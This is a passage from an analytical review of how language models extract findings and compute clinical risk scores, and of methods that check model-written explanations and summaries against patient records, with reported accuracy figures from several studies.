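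Asking only questions whose answers could affect the result halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating missing findings as normal put about one in twelve patients in too low a risk category, yet MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for medical calculations, does this.

The last row shows that accuracy alone can mislead. When the simulated clinician sometimes didn't know the answer or got it wrong, treating missing values as normal had the highest accuracy. A system that does this rarely asks questions, so it rarely has to give up, and the study counts giving up as an error. But it put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the system that asked only questions that could matter.

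The agent's results are a fair challenge to the whole design, because it was just as accurate with a reliable clinician and, on messier notes, slightly more accurate than code working from Haiku's findings (99.8% against 98.6%). Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim that separating the steps is more accurate than using a capable agent. The stronger argument for separating them is that errors become easier to see and less harmful. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, missed 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent, but it marked them unknown, so the system asked a few more questions and still chose the right category 99.8% of the time.

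Haiku's typical error was more dangerous. About once in 45 cases, it marked an undocumented finding as absent, and the code did not prompt for the missing information. Such errors presumably passed the quotation check because the quoted words were in the note, even though they didn't support the answer.

The accuracy figures are probably optimistic, because the notes are synthetic and come from the same family of models as Haiku. A small comparison with notes by Qwen suggested that the shared family raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Vera Zúñiga therefore also ran the extraction on 584 published case reports about real patients. Only 52% of the reports contained enough information to determine the risk category. The figure was 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding a blood clot in the lung, 49% for CURB-65 and 13% for HEART. Treating missing findings as normal gave the right category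 in 69% of the reports. The range of possible scores included the true category in 93%, so in the other 7% an extraction error had ruled it out.

Coded histories would do even worse, because they rarely record that a patient does not have a disease. The invented man with atrial fibrillation has one documented point on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, for his age. Nothing in his record rules out heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease or a previous stroke, so his score could be anything from 1 to 7. When only a drug implied a disease, as metformin implies diabetes here, Vera Zúñiga accepted both "present" and "unknown" as correct.

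### Reading errors and arithmetic errors

A wrong score can come from misreading the record or from miscalculating. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) distinguished these errors. Eleven models read 30 invented outpatient cases and applied the European Society of Cardiology's rules, which use the SCORE2 formula to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.97 to 0.99. They did much worse on the final risk categories, where the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.69 for agreement with a panel of cardiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

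The researchers then ran the formula in code on the values the models had extracted. Agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model, so most of the errors were in the calculation. The recalculation covered only the cases to which SCORE2 applies, which may have been easier, and 30 cases give imprecise estimates. Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss because it appeared in all eleven models.

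Real records are harder to read. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026) used routine reports from a German heart centre on 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Six models calculated CHA₂DS₂-VASc, HAS-BLED (bleeding risk) and EuroSCORE II (the risk of death from heart surgery), and the study compared their results with expert consensus scores.

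| Source of the score | Agreement with experts (1 is perfect) | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieved reference documents | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model extracts, code calculates | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The pipeline was clearly the best, and the physicians' low agreement shows how often hospitals already work with wrong scores. The pipeline also gave the models rules written by experts, so its results can't be attributed to the code alone. The error column mixes percentages for EuroSCORE II with points for the other scores. The average of 5.81 probably reflects some very poor EuroSCORE estimates.

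Code doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so the pipeline's remaining disagreement with the experts must come mainly from reading and interpreting the reports. Vera Zúñiga's case reports also suggest that extraction is less reliable from real text than from the invented outpatient cases. Haiku's findings matched the benchmark's annotations for 86% of inputs overall and 73% for HEART. Some of the annotations are wrong, and HEART includes a judgment of how suspicious the patient's story sounds, on which two doctors could easily differ.

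A model can also call the risk calculator directly. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, connected GPT-4 to QRisk3, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, and to its documentation. The system answered 126 of 127 questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4 alone, partly because some questions required running the calculator. When asked to list QRisk3's 21 inputs, GPT-4 alone left out at least one in every attempt and invented at least one, such as asthma, in nine attempts out of ten. A model told to apply a named score from memory may therefore apply a different one. The connected system shows users which tool it ran and with what inputs, so they can check the inputs against the record.

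### Tracing numbers to the input

A calculator produces a score without a written justification. In a written justification, the numbers are the easiest part to check. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gets its risk score from a trained predictor and uses a language model only to explain the score in three sentences. Its number filter requires at least 90% of the numbers in the explanation to be traceable, and a second check covers the format.

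In a test on 180 explanations, the two checks rejected seven, all wrongly. Four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the format check flagged "white" as a description of the patient's race. The other three mentioned the 12 hours that the prediction covers, and the number 12 was missing from the filter's list. The study rightly reports no detection rate for the filter, because nobody checked the 173 accepted explanations for errors.

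Even a perfect number filter would miss wrong words. A fault in the same system labelled every change in a blood test as "rising", so the language model received a falling troponin as a rising one. An explanation that repeated the error would pass the filter as long as its numbers matched. The prompt also presented the predictor's five most influential inputs as physiological drivers, although the top one was often the time since admission (38% of explanations) or the absence of a lactate test (22%). Both are real inputs to the score, but neither measures the patient's body.

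### Checking each claim against the record

Written claims have to be checked differently. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 70B to split a summary into short claims. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's notes, and the same model labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 claims and sentences about 100 patients.

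VeriFact's verdicts on model-written summaries matched the clinicians' final labels for 88.8% of short claims and 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% and 84.7%, respectively. But most of these claims were supported, and supported claims are easy to agree on. When at least one of three clinicians marked a short claim as not supported, agreement among them was only 34%, hardly better than chance, so the labels are least reliable for the unsupported claims that a detector is meant to find.

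Retrieval also has a large effect. Agreement on short claims fell from 88.8% to 70.9% when the system retrieved five facts per claim instead of 50. A detector may therefore flag some claims as unsupported when the evidence for them is in a part of the record it never retrieved.

The order of the evidence can also change the verdict. One claim was that a patient had become confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but doctors attributed the confusion to infection. VeriFact rejected the claim when the facts were sorted by relevance but accepted it when the same facts were sorted by time. In accepting it, VeriFact cited the nurse's note, although the nurse hadn't written that the pill caused the confusion. A list of drivers contains many implied causal claims, so this kind of error would matter there.

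Stricter instructions might help. The checking prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treats certainty as part of a claim, so a claim of "pulmonary embolism" contradicts a reference that lists it only as suspected. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not use outside clinical knowledge" and has the checker label plausible but unmentioned claims as not addressed. This safeguard relies on another source-only instruction, which a model may also break.

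*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using fixed rules for the verdict. Its program matches each statement to the most similar one in the record, then compares details such as negation, numbers and the order of events. In a test on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, about one in nine of its positive verdicts was wrong (precision 0.89), and it missed nearly one in five of the statements it should have picked out (recall 0.82). Fixed rules are easy to inspect but can be medically crude. One rule requires antibiotics wherever a summary mentions pneumonia, which is wrong for many viral cases.

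Error rates like these become a bigger problem when invented drivers are rare. If 40 of 1,000 drivers are invented, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 36 invented drivers and 96 genuine ones. Almost three-quarters of its warnings would be false, so doctors may start to ignore its warnings.

In a small study, people can check the model's evidence by hand. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators checked the patient's record for every feature that a model's risk explanation cited, such as a raised heart rate. They also looked for social details, such as homelessness, that the model might have inferred from demographic data.

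*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Haredasht, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find what a summary leaves out, which checking its claims can't reveal. Clinicians list the key facts for a patient, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes each one. The vote agreed closely with a panel of doctors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). To use this method for a risk score, somebody would have to list the facts that matter for the particular outcome for each patient in the test.

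### Sending errors back to the model

A detector can also help the model correct its own text. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B summarise hospital stays for patients. A detector marked suspicious passages, and the model revised them. The researchers also trained the model on pairs of original and revised summaries so that it would prefer the revised kind. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading counted the errors.

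| Version | Unsupported | Contradicted by the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| After training on revised summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Revision with a detector cut the total from 29 to 22 (24%), and training cut it to 15 (48%). The counts are small. If they were independent, a difference as large as the first would arise by chance about 40% of the time, and one as large as the second about 5% of the time. The last two rows are also the best of several versions. Still, unsupported statements fell substantially, from 21 to 7, and those are the errors that would put an invented driver on a list.

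The second row is directly relevant to source-only instructions. The revision prompt included an instruction not to "invent or infer new diagnoses, medications, procedures, or dates", which the original prompt lacked. Unsupported statements nevertheless rose from 21 to 29, and unsupported medications from one to six. The revision prompt also included an instruction to add important missing information, which may well explain the rise, so this isn't a clean test of the ban, but the ban clearly didn't prevent the additions. The prompt used with the detector contained the same ban, and the main difference was that it showed the model which passages to doubt.

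Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues don't report how often their detectors were wrong, but they acknowledge that false alarms and missed errors limit the method. A false alarm could lead the model to delete a real risk factor, and a count of hallucinations would not include that deletion.

### What a matching quotation can't establish

A matching quotation doesn't prove that a fact is relevant, still true or the most important one. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact can treat an old misdiagnosis as true even after a later note corrects it. Dates next to each quotation would help a doctor notice an old entry, and code could search for later entries on the same condition. Deciding whether a new scan outweighs an old suspicion would still take clinical judgment or another model.

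A validated calculator deals with relevance by fixing its inputs in advance, but many outcomes have no such calculator. For example, doctors have no widely used points system for the chance that a patient will develop lupus within a year, one of the outcomes in Gao and colleagues' study. A hospital with enough past cases could train a predictor on facts extracted by a language model, as was done for the appendicitis system, and then check its calibration. Without enough cases, the model could still list dated quotations for a doctor to weigh, without giving a risk score.
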